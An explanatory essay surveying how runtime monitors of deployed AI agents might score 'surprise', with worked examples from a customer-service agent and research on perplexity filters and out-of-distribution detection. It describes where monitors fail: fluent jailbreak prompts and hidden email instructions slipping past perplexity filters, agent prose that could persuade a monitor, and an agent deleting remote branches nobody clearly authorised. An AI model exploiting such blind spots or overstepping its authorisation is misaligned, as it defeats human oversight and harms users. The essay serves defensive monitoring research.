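# Which kind of surprise should monitors of deployed AI models track?

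## What a runtime monitor does and four meanings of surprise

A runtime monitor scores the actions of a deployed AI model as they happen and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. It is one form of post-deployment monitoring. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define post-deployment monitoring broadly enough to cover any measurement of a system in use. They argue that tests before release are not sufficient, partly because a model may behave differently when given the same input twice. They also report that validated methods for post-deployment monitoring, and even a common vocabulary, are still at an early stage.

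A monitor can look for surprising actions, on the assumption that a model doing something dangerous will also be doing something unusual. An action can be surprising because it is improbable, because it contradicts a definite expectation, or because it changes the monitor's estimates about the model. People also use "surprise" loosely for the model's uncertainty before it acts. An action is often surprising in one sense but not another, so a designer has to choose which sense to track, or have the monitor judge harm directly instead.

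### How an agent works and what a monitor can see

The models discussed here work as agents. An agent receives a task, reasons about it, calls a tool such as file access, search or payment, reads what the tool returns, and repeats the cycle until it finishes. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents one run as a sequence (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where each a is an action and each s is the state of the system. This sequence is the agent's trajectory. The survey lists customer support among the services that already use agents. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent might look up the order (a₁), read that the parcel left on Tuesday (s₁) and write a reply (a₂).

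A log of the trajectory is the easiest evidence for a monitor to obtain. The auditing software in *A^2E* (2026) records an agent's reasoning, model calls and tool use, with inputs and outputs. Reading all of this does not necessarily help a monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's own prose so that it could not persuade the monitor to approve an action, and they removed tool results because attackers can plant instructions there. When they put both back, the monitor did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. However, the restricted monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026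 that this design had become standard on several subscription plans.

Calculating a surprise score requires probabilities as well as text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one. A tool call is a string of tokens, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the call in that exact wording. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.09. The probabilities can also come from a second model given the same trajectory, and the choice of model matters a good deal.

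Sometimes a monitor can also read activations, the internal numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of a Google model. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. The team's findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, which check for users' requests for help with cyberattacks and so score the model's input rather than an agent's actions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes probes for agents. These read the activations just before a tool call and estimate whether the task needs a tool and how risky the call is. Software then uses the estimates to allow, review or block the call.

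An alarm's timing limits what it can prevent. The system in *TrajAD* (2026) checks each step of a trajectory for anomalies and, if it finds one at step t, halts the run before step t+1. That is soon enough if the agent has only opened the wrong order, but too late if step t sent customer data outside the company. To prevent that, the monitor would have to score the tool call before the software executes it, as Anthropic's does.

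### From a score to an alarm

Most of the theory behind thresholds comes from anomaly detection, a branch of statistics and machine learning used to detect fraud, faults and intrusions. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. Formally, the anomalies are the set {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}, where p⁺(x) is the probability density of x under normal behaviour and τ is the threshold. Examples of abnormal behaviour are usually scarce and seldom cover all the ways things can go wrong, so the standard approach is to model the normal cases and treat departures from them as suspect.

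For an agent, an engineer might collect 1,000 harmless runs, score each one, and set the threshold so that 10 of them exceed it. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions or runs that the monitor flags, is then 1 per cent. It stays near 1 per cent only while later harmless runs resemble the sample, and Ruff and colleagues warn that normal behaviour can shift. In a shop, a holiday sale might cause such a shift. The procedure also doesn't show how many harmful runs the monitor will catch, because the sample contains none.

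Reducing a monitor's false alarms usually means accepting more misses. Anthropic's monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of a numerical score, but the same trade-off appears between its two stages. The first stage, told to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 real calls and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions. Adding the second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 real dangerous actions.

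Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on validation data, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. They also tried two thresholds instead of one. The system used the probe's verdict when its score was very low or very high, and sent the cases in between to a full language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, even though it sent fewer than a tenth of cases to the language model.

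A low false-alarm rate per action can mean a high rate per run. At 0.4 per cent per call, an agent that makes 100 checked calls has about a one-in-three chance of setting off at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Anthropic keeps this tolerable by letting the agent try another route after a block and stopping it only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common harmful actions are.

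Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful runs score 7 and 3 and two harmless runs score 5 and 2, the harmful run scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag most harmless runs, a monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still catch few harmful runs at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

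### Probability, surprisal, entropy and belief

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, or −log₂ p in bits. An event with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits, and a certain event has 0. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, point out that surprisal always depends on a context or model, even when the formula does not show one.

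Entropy is average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the predicted distribution over the agent's next action. It is high when the probability is spread over many actions and low when one action has most of it.

A prior is the probability an observer gives to a hypothesis before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the probability after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under a rival hypothesis divided by its probability under the normal one. For example, an observer thinks a coin is either fair (the normal hypothesis) or two-headed (the rival), with a prior of 0.5 for each, and then sees it land heads on three tosses. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair coin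 does it one time in eight, so the likelihood ratio is 8, and the posterior for "two-headed" rises to 8/9, or about 0.89.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compare a posterior with a prior, it averages the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior probability over all hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. For the coin, the result is about 0.50 bits. It would have been zero if the three tosses had not changed the observer's beliefs. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, whose theory Barto and colleagues review, called this change in belief Bayesian surprise.

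### Rare, novel, surprising, dangerous

In everyday speech, people use "rare", "novel" and "surprising" interchangeably, and Barto and colleagues complain that much of the scientific literature does the same with novelty and surprise. A rare event seldom happens. A novel event is one the observer has never met, so nothing close to it is in memory. A surprising event conflicts with an expectation. Something that happened once, long ago and memorably, is rare but not novel. A driver who presses the unlock button and finds the car door locked is surprised by something familiar. Rare events need not be surprising either. Barto and colleagues retell Günther Palm's example of a lottery that draws 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41. Nobody is astonished, yet the equally improbable draw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 would astonish everyone.

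Ruff and colleagues use cats to illustrate a related distinction. If cats are the normal class, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, a newly created breed is a novelty, and a dog, which comes from a different source, is an anomaly in the strict sense. They then set the distinction aside because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. That is reasonable for a review of methods, but the distinction matters to someone running a monitor, who wants alerts about anomalies and preferably not about every outlier.

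Danger is separate from surprise because it depends on what an action does and whether anyone authorised it. Wang and colleagues define anomalies in agent systems as events that interrupt a task or keep it from being completed effectively, but a harmful action may do neither. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (disused lines of work on a piece of software). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic notes that such overreach tends to look like reasonable problem-solving.

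### Four cases from one shop

In this section's example, a shop uses an agent for customer service. The agent can read orders and customer records, reply to customers, issue refunds and export the customer table, a file with every customer's details. A monitor predicts each action before the agent takes it. The probabilities below are for an agent that is behaving normally. Each action counts as a single outcome, however the agent words the call.

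| Case | Prediction under normal behaviour | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any of 1,000 customer records, 0.001 each | Opens one of them | Harmless |
| 2 | Read order 0.970, reply 0.029, export customer table 0.001 | Exports the table, though nobody asked for it | Harmful |
| 3 | The same as in case 2 | Exports the table because the owner requested it; the monitor has not read the request | Harmless |
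| 4 | Read order 0.60, refund 0.30, reply 0.10 | Refunds a thief who tells a plausible story | Harmful |

Cases 1 and 3 are harmless, and cases 2 and 4 are harmful. The actions in cases 1 and 2 have the same probability, 0.001, but in case 1 no record was more likely than the one the agent opened, whereas in case 2 nearly all the probability was on reading the order. The probabilities in cases 2 and 3 are identical, so no score the monitor computes from them alone can distinguish the two cases. Case 4 is difficult for a different reason, because this agent ordinarily issues refunds and this one is harmful because of a fact about the customer.

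Surprise can mean four things here. Surprisal measures how improbable the agent's action was. Expectation contrast measures how much less probable the action was than a more expected alternative. Bayesian surprise measures how much the action changed the monitor's beliefs, such as whether the agent is still behaving normally. Predictive entropy measures how spread out the prediction was before the agent acted.

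### Where the four notions sit among eighteen

Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed many more. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, collected ten measures which, with variants for environments that can change abruptly, make 18 definitions. They sort these into four groups by what each one quantifies:

- Prediction surprise is a mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Surprisal belongs here.
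- Change-point detection surprise concerns whether the environment has just changed. Its main member is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if a change has occurred divided by its probability if none has.
- Confidence-corrected surprise gives a violated expectation more weight when the observer held it with more confidence.
- Information gain surprise is the size of the update in the observer's beliefs. Bayesian surprise belongs here, although the taxonomy computes the divergence in the opposite direction from Itti and Baldi, as prior against posterior. For the coin that gives 0.67 bits instead of 0.50, so figures from the two conventions are not interchangeable.

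Expectation contrast is not one of the ten measures. It is most similar to those in the first group, which also compare what happened with what the observer expected.

Modirshanechi and colleagues also show when two definitions of surprise differ only in appearance. If one measure always rises when another rises, both put every set of events in the same order, and an experiment that compares only how well each explains a response can't distinguish them. This is true of surprisal and "state prediction error", which is one minus the probability of what happened. A monitor using either measure would therefore raise exactly the same alarms, once the threshold is converted, and have the same AUROC. Bayesian surprise is different because it can't be calculated from surprisal alone; it also requires the observer's full set of beliefs.

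Predictive entropy falls outside the taxonomy because each of the 18 definitions takes an observation as input, along with the context and the observer's beliefs. Predictive entropy needs only the prediction, so a monitor can compute it before the agent acts. It measures uncertainty rather than a reaction to an event. In case 2, it has the same value whether the agent then reads the order or exports the customer table.

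## The case for flagging improbable actions

The simplest monitor based on surprise flags any improbable action. This applies Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly, since an action's probability is at or below a threshold τ exactly when its surprisal is at or above −log₂ τ.

The main advantage of flagging improbable actions is that it needs no examples of harm, only harmless runs, which accumulate every day. In *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for computer logs, where a slow, well-hidden intrusion leaves a few traces among many ordinary entries. They trained a language model only on harmless entries, then scored each new entry by how badly the model predicted it from the entries before it. They assumed that an attack changes the vocabulary, syntax or order of events, so the model assigns its entries low probabilities. The detector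 was competitive with strong existing ones and still worked on logs that hadn't been carefully cleaned.

Examples of harm can still get into a detector that supposedly works without them. When Otsu and colleagues reproduced an earlier system, AIRTAG, they found that its training and test files contained marks identifying malicious entries. When they removed the marks, an AIRTAG filter meant to reduce false alarms stopped working.

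Surprisal also covers kinds of trouble that nobody listed in advance. A classifier that recognises data theft may miss an agent that starts cancelling orders, whereas a model of normal behaviour gives both a low probability if neither normally happens. If a malfunctioning agent is equally likely to take any action on a fixed list, then by a standard result in statistics (the Neyman–Pearson lemma), no other score catches more of its actions than surprisal does at the same false-alarm rate. Someone who knows nothing about how agents fail might reasonably start by assuming that all the actions are equally likely.

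The method also takes little compute. The agent's model has already calculated the token probabilities, so the monitor only has to store them and do some arithmetic. If a second model calculated them instead, it would have to read the trajectory but not generate any text. Otsu and colleagues chose small models so that each computer could run its own detector.

### From token probabilities to an alarm

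To judge an observed action, the monitor needs a reference distribution, which gives the probabilities of the possible actions. It also has to combine the surprisals of an action's tokens into one score. In the earlier example of a three-token tool call, the tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so their surprisals are 0.15, 1 and 2.32 bits. The sum, 3.47 bits, is the surprisal of the whole call. The mean is 1.16 bits and the maximum is 2.32 bits. Many researchers report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the mean surprisal in bits, or about 2.2 here, and ranks texts in the same order as the mean.

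Each way of combining the tokens overlooks something. The table shows four invented outputs from the shop's agent.

| Output | Token surprisals, in bits | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refund to an unfamiliar account | 19 tokens at 0.1, one at 9 | 10.9 | 0.55 | 9 |
| Harmful message, oddly worded throughout | 40 tokens at 2 | 80 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Harmless long reply | 200 tokens at 0.6 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
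| Harmless reply with a rare surname | 39 tokens at 0.3, one at 12 | 23.7 | 0.59 | 12 |

The sum is highest for the harmless long reply because it is long. Dividing by length solves that problem, and the resulting mean is highest for the oddly worded message. But the mean is lowest for the harmful refund, because it averages the one token that matters with 19 predictable ones. The maximum is high for the refund, but it is even higher for a customer's surname, and it makes the oddly worded message look unremarkable.

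Researchers have tried various compromises. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which concerns robots whose control models write actions as tokens, uses both the maximum, as a measure of worst-case uncertainty, and the mean, as a smoother estimate. *TRACER* (2026) filters out function words and other highly predictable tokens before averaging, because they can otherwise swamp the rest. A windowed score averages each short stretch of text, perhaps ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. A running sum, known as CUSUM, adds up how far each token exceeds the normal level and returns to zero whenever the total would become negative:

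Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the standardised score of token t, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. A persistent shift builds up in W, while the effect of an isolated spike fades as ordinary tokens follow.

How a monitor combines token surprisals can determine whether it is useful. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 prompts with machine-generated endings designed to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexities. Using token surprisals from one version of the Llama 2 model, the mean over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.46, no better than guessing, as intended by the matching. The maximum reached 0.78 and the running sum 0.92. A running sum suits these attacks because each filled a continuous stretch of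 text. The maximum would be better for detecting a single wrong account number in a tool call. *CURA* (2026) reports that, for a computer-use agent, even the best combination of token probabilities was less informative than several signals taken from the agent's behaviour.

The monitor can also score whole actions, as in the shop example, so that it doesn't penalise an action for its wording. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, describes how a language model divides the probability of an answer such as "Paris" among variants such as "PARIS". If a model splits an action's probability evenly among eight wordings, each wording has 3 bits more surprisal than the action. To score the action, the monitor must add up the probabilities of all the action's wordings, which is manageable for a short menu of tools but hard for free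 text.

The last step is to set the threshold on healthy runs. This applies to any score, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) does it for a monitor that isn't based on surprisal. Skipping this step can make a monitor useless. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) monitored a small model solving mathematics problems, using a score that combined uncertainty with repetition. With an uncalibrated baseline, the monitor flagged about 93 per cent of solutions. After they set the baseline from healthy solutions, about 60 per cent of the solutions it flagged were failing, compared with 38 per cent of all solutions. The false-alarm rate was still above their 5 per cent target.

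### Surprisal in the four shop cases

Opening one of 1,000 equally likely customer records (case 1), exporting the customer table without being asked (case 2) and exporting it at the owner's request (case 3) all had a probability of 0.001, so each scores 9.97 bits. The refund to the thief (case 4) had a probability of 0.30 and scores 1.74 bits.

A threshold of 9 bits would catch the unasked export, but it would also flag every customer record the agent opened. Calibrating on healthy runs doesn't help. Suppose that 2 per cent of the agent's harmless steps are record openings, and the engineer accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of steps. The threshold then has to be high enough to let record openings pass at 9.97 bits, so the monitor misses the export. Lowering the threshold to catch the refund would be worse, because an ordinary reply to the customer at that step has a probability of 0.10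 and a surprisal of 3.32 bits, so the monitor would flag every reply too.

The mathematical argument for surprisal fails here because the list of possible actions isn't fixed. The list has 1,000 entries in case 1 and three in case 2, and surprisal doesn't adjust for the difference. A monitor that uses surprisal alone therefore can't distinguish an arbitrary choice from an export that nobody asked for.

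### When unfamiliar images looked more probable

So far, the problem has been harmless actions with high surprisal. Research on image models in the late 2010s found the opposite problem, where data from an unfamiliar source had low surprisal. Many researchers had expected a model of normal images to assign low probability to any other kind of image.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this with Glow, a model that can calculate a probability density for any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks. Then they used it to score CIFAR-10 photographs held out from training and pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The house numbers were out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they came from a different source than the training data,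 so they should have had higher surprisal.

The house-number images had lower surprisal than unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the model had learned from photographs of that kind. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464. Bits per dimension is an image's surprisal divided by the 3,072 numbers that make up the image, so a whole house-number image was on average about 3,300 bits less surprising than a photograph.

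The whole distribution of scores shifted, not just those of a few odd images, and two other types of generative model gave the same result. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

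Variance explains most of this. If a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, new data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 will lie closer to the peak, where the density is highest. On average, the new data will have about 0.54 bits less surprisal per dimension than the model's training data, even though they come from a different distribution.

Nalisnick and colleagues derived a general version of this. If two data sets have the same mean, the difference in their average log-density is approximately

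½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_new − Σ_train)]

where x₀ is the shared mean, ∇² log p(x₀) describes how the log-density curves there, and the Σ terms are the covariances of the two data sets. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. If the density curves downwards from a peak and the new data vary less, both factors are negative and the difference is positive, so the new data look more probable. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less. For a restricted version of Glow, the team showed that the approximation predicts this result whatever values the model learns in training.

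The account also correctly predicts that making an image greyer raises its probability under the models. Images of a single colour had the lowest surprisal, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model, apparently because the models had learned simple statistics such as contrast rather than what the pictures showed.

These were small image models, so the figures are weak evidence of how a modern language model would score a tool call. But the problem with treating low surprisal as a sign of normality doesn't depend on images or poor training, since it arises even with a coin whose probabilities are known exactly.

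### Why the most probable sequence is atypical

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and a surprisal of 15.2 bits. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable and has a surprisal of 46.9 bits. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for 13 per cent of all runs. About 94 per cent of runs have between 5 and 15 tails.

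A monitor that flags only high surprisal would never flag 100 heads in a row, because no other sequence has lower surprisal, even though anyone watching would suspect that someone had switched the coin.

Information theorists describe the sequences that actually turn up as the typical set. A sequence of N outcomes belongs to it if its average surprisal is close to the entropy H:

|−(1/N) log₂ p(x₁, …, x_N) − H| ≤ ε

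where ε is a small tolerance. For this coin, H is 0.469 bits per toss. With ε set at 0.16, the typical set consists of the sequences with 5 to 15 tails. A run of 100 heads averages only 0.152 bits per toss, so it falls outside the set for being too predictable.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test for image models. They compared the average surprisal of a batch of images with the average for the training set, which served as an estimate of the entropy. If the two differed by more than a threshold in either direction, they classified the batch as OOD. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew batches of the same size from normal images held back from training, and chose a value that 99 per cent of those batches stayed within.

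The test largely fixed the original failure, provided it had enough images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42 per cent of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches of them, while flagging about 1 per cent of normal batches. With a model trained on house numbers, it flagged 98 per cent of two-image CIFAR-10 batches.

The test failed on other pairs of datasets. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20 per cent of batches from CIFAR-100, a related collection of photographs, even when each batch contained 150 images. For a Glow model trained on celebrities' faces, CIFAR images had almost the same distribution of surprisals as faces, so no threshold could separate them. Results also depended heavily on the type of model. The test flagged 99 per cent of two-image batches from the NotMNIST collection when it used one model trained on clothing, but only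 about 1 per cent when it used another, even with batches of 25. The test reduces each batch to one average, and two very different sources can have the same average.

Batches are also a problem for a runtime monitor. The steps of one trajectory could serve as a batch, but they are not independent, and one harmful step may barely change the average. If the monitor waits for ten bad steps, most of the damage may already be done.

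### Subtracting the surprisal that was expected

The idea behind typicality suggests a fix that works on one action at a time. The monitor subtracts the entropy of its prediction at that step, rather than one entropy for the whole model, from the surprisal of the agent's action. The difference shows how much more surprising the action was than the average surprisal under that prediction.

| Case | Surprisal | Entropy of the prediction | Difference |
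|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens one of 1,000 records | 9.97 | 9.97 | 0.00 |
| 2. Exports the table unasked | 9.97 | 0.20 | 9.77 |
| 3. Exports the table at the owner's request | 9.97 | 0.20 | 9.77 |
| 4. Refunds a thief | 1.74 | 1.30 | 0.44 |

The arbitrary choice of a record now scores 0, because an improbable choice was expected, while the unrequested export keeps nearly all its surprisal. This removes the worst source of false alarms in the shop. It doesn't help with cases 3 and 4, because the requested export still looks exactly like the unrequested one and the refund to the thief still looks ordinary. Other repairs use likelihood ratios.

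Subtracting the entropy has a weakness when the monitor uses the model's own probabilities. Ettifouri and colleagues point out that if a model picks its tokens from the same distribution used to calculate the entropy, the difference averages exactly zero, whatever the model is doing. The score then measures whether the model is sampling consistently from its own predictions, which a malfunctioning model also does.

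Suppose the shop's agent has read planted instructions to export the customer table and now gives the export a probability of 0.99. By the agent's own probabilities, the export has a surprisal of 0.01 bits and the prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so surprisal minus entropy is slightly below zero. The monitor gets 9.77 bits only if it uses probabilities that describe the agent's normal behavior.

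The same thing happens when a model gets stuck repeating itself. Each repeated token has a probability near 1, so surprisal and entropy are both near zero. Ettifouri and colleagues checked this on artificial token sequences. Their monitor added up the differences between surprisal and entropy over each sequence and raised an alarm if the total strayed too far from zero. It flagged 63 per cent of the healthy sequences but only 42 per cent of the confident loops. They built the sequences to isolate this weakness, so the percentages don't predict how often it would occur in practice. To catch loops, they added a separate check for repeated text.

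### Perplexity filters for adversarial prompts

The best-known use of surprisal in AI security is screening a model's inputs rather than its actions. In 2023, researchers showed that an automated search could find strings of text that made chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. The strings were mostly gibberish, so screening for high perplexity was an obvious defence. Alon and Kamfonas found in 2023 that nearly 90 per cent of strings from one such attack had a perplexity above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026).

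Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters on five chatbots. One measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other measured it in windows of ten tokens. They set the threshold at the highest value among harmful requests without gibberish attached. The whole-prompt filter caught at least 99 per cent of the attacks on every model, and the windowed filter caught practically all of them.

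The filters also raised false alarms. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged about 6 per cent of ordinary instructions and the windowed one about 9 per cent, with large differences between models. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to refuse that many legitimate requests and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead. Their threshold may have contributed to the false alarms, because they set it on a narrow set of short harmful requests rather than on ordinary traffic.

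By 2025, the filter's limits were clearer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which an attacker hides instructions in an email to make an AI assistant send out the user's passport number. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless emails, a perplexity filter caught 75 per cent of gibberish attacks on one Gemini 1.5 model and about 69 per cent on another. It caught none of the attacks written in readable language. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a threshold that works for one kind of content may fail for another. One advantage of the filter is that it need not add any computation.

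Fluent attacks generally escape these filters. Pratap and colleagues audited a perplexity filter and other defences using publicly circulating prompts that read like ordinary requests. The filter flagged none of them in 3,000 recorded tests.

A perplexity filter can still save money as a first stage. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used one to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a separate model that judges whether a prompt is unsafe. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks, a windowed filter cut calls to Llama Guard by 18 per cent. The combined system did as well as Llama Guard alone on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. However, the filter can pass fluent attacks as normal, and those never reach Llama Guard.

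## The case for flagging actions that contradict an expectation

An improbable action is more suspicious when it contradicts an expectation. In the shop, opening an arbitrary customer record and exporting the customer table have the same surprisal, but only the export contradicts an expectation, and a strong one.

A monitor can measure expectation contrast by comparing an action with a more probable one. It can also compare two explanations of the same action, such as normal behaviour and an attack. Comparing explanations takes more work because it requires a model of what might have gone wrong as well as a model of normal behaviour.

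### Comparing the action with a more probable one

The idea that surprise depends on contrast comes from psychology. In 2003, Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren asked people about Erik, a runner in a 5,000-metre race with two laps to go. Some read that all the runners were bunched together, while others read that Erik was second, behind a single leader and far ahead of everyone else. According to Maguire, Maguire and Keane, in *Making Sense of Surprise*, people who read about the single leader gave Erik a better chance of winning than those who read about the bunched runners (37.4 per cent on average against 14.1 per cent), but also rated a win as more surprising (4.16 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). If surprise depended only on probability, they should have rated it as less surprising.

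Teigen and Keren concluded that an outcome is surprising when it contrasts with one that people expected more. A win from second place contradicts the expectation that the leader will win, while a win from the bunch goes against no particular expectation. Surprise also rose each time they increased the contrast in other ways, such as by making outcomes more novel. The race is only modest evidence, because the ratings differ by 0.2 points and people found a win from the bunch quite surprising even though no other runner stood out.

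Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso (2004), in *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents*, looked for a formula. They were designing software agents that explore an environment and investigate whatever surprises them most, and they wanted the agents' surprise to resemble people's. Ten people read 20 short scenarios about elections and sports games with two to four possible winners. They estimated each contestant's chances and rated their surprise at the result. Of the formulas that Macedo and colleagues compared with these ratings, the best was

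surprise = log₂(1 + P(most expected) − P(observed))

This measure is 0 when the most expected outcome happens, and reaches its maximum of 1 when an outcome with a probability of 0 happens instead of one that was certain. Its average correlation with the ratings was 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the plain difference between the two probabilities and 0.81 for one minus the probability of what happened. This last measure did badly mainly because it treats a favourite's win as surprising. If two candidates each have a 40 per cent chance of winning and a third has 20 per cent, it gives a score of 0.6 when one of the favourites wins, but people felt no surprise.

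The 0.98 correlation probably overstates the fit somewhat, because Macedo and colleagues arrived at the formula after seeing the same ratings. They also left surprisal out of the reported comparison because its scale differs from the ratings' scale, although a correlation doesn't depend on scale. Surprisal ranks outcomes in the same order as one minus the probability, so it would have the same problem with favourites. A monitor doesn't need the formula's logarithm, because the plain difference ranks actions in the same order.

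The table applies the formula to the shop and adds two harmless replies that the agent might have sent instead.

| Action | Most expected action's probability | Observed action's probability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: opens one of 1,000 records | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Cases 2 and 3: exports the table | 0.970 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Harmless reply at the same step | 0.970 | 0.029 | 0.96 |
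| Case 4: refunds a thief | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Harmless reply at the same step | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

The arbitrary choice of a record scores 0, as it did when the monitor subtracted entropy from surprisal, and the export scores close to the maximum. But the harmless reply at the same step, which is 29 times as common as the export, scores almost as high, because subtracting probabilities barely distinguishes one chance in 100 from one in 1,000. At a more predictable step, where the agent reads the order with probability 0.99 and replies with probability 0.01, the reply would score 0.99 and outrank the export.

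Dividing the probabilities instead of subtracting them solves this problem. The logarithm of P(most expected)/P(observed) is 9.92 bits for the export, 5.06 bits for the reply at the same step, and 6.63 bits for the reply at the more predictable step.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as one action. Maguire and colleagues describe a woman who knocks on her parents' door. Either parent might open it, so neither has much more than a 50 per cent chance, and the expectation that a stranger contradicts is fairly weak. The stranger still seems just as surprising. In the shop, suppose the agent normally opens any of 999 records, each with probability 0.001, and exports the table with probability 0.001. The export has a contrast of 0 because no single alternative was more likely. If the monitor instead counts opening any record as one action, that action has probability 0.999 and the export's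 contrast rises to nearly 1. Subtracting entropy fails in the same way unless the monitor groups the records.

### Where contrast falls short as an account of surprise

Maguire and colleagues also tested whether contrast predicts people's surprise. They used 16 everyday scenarios in which something unexpected happened, such as an alarm clock failing to ring before a job interview. Some participants rated the surprise and others estimated probabilities. Contrast did not significantly predict surprise (correlation 0.30), but the probability of the unexpected event did (−0.52). With so few scenarios, a moderate effect of contrast could have gone undetected.

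The results may conflict less than they seem to. Macedo and colleagues included wins by favourites, which contradict no expectation, and much of contrast's advantage comes from those wins. In the test by Maguire and colleagues, every unexpected event contradicted an expectation. Contrast may therefore be good at recognising when an event contradicts no expectation, but add little when an event does contradict one.

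Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the formula. Participants rated the chance of rain the next day and their surprise at it. If they had read that it rains one day a week, they put the chance at 15 per cent and their surprise at 2.6 out of 7. If they had read that high pressure would bring clear, sunny weather, they put the chance at 16 per cent but their surprise at 5.2. The formula gives nearly equal scores in the two cases, because the chance of the alternative, no rain, was about 85 per cent in both.

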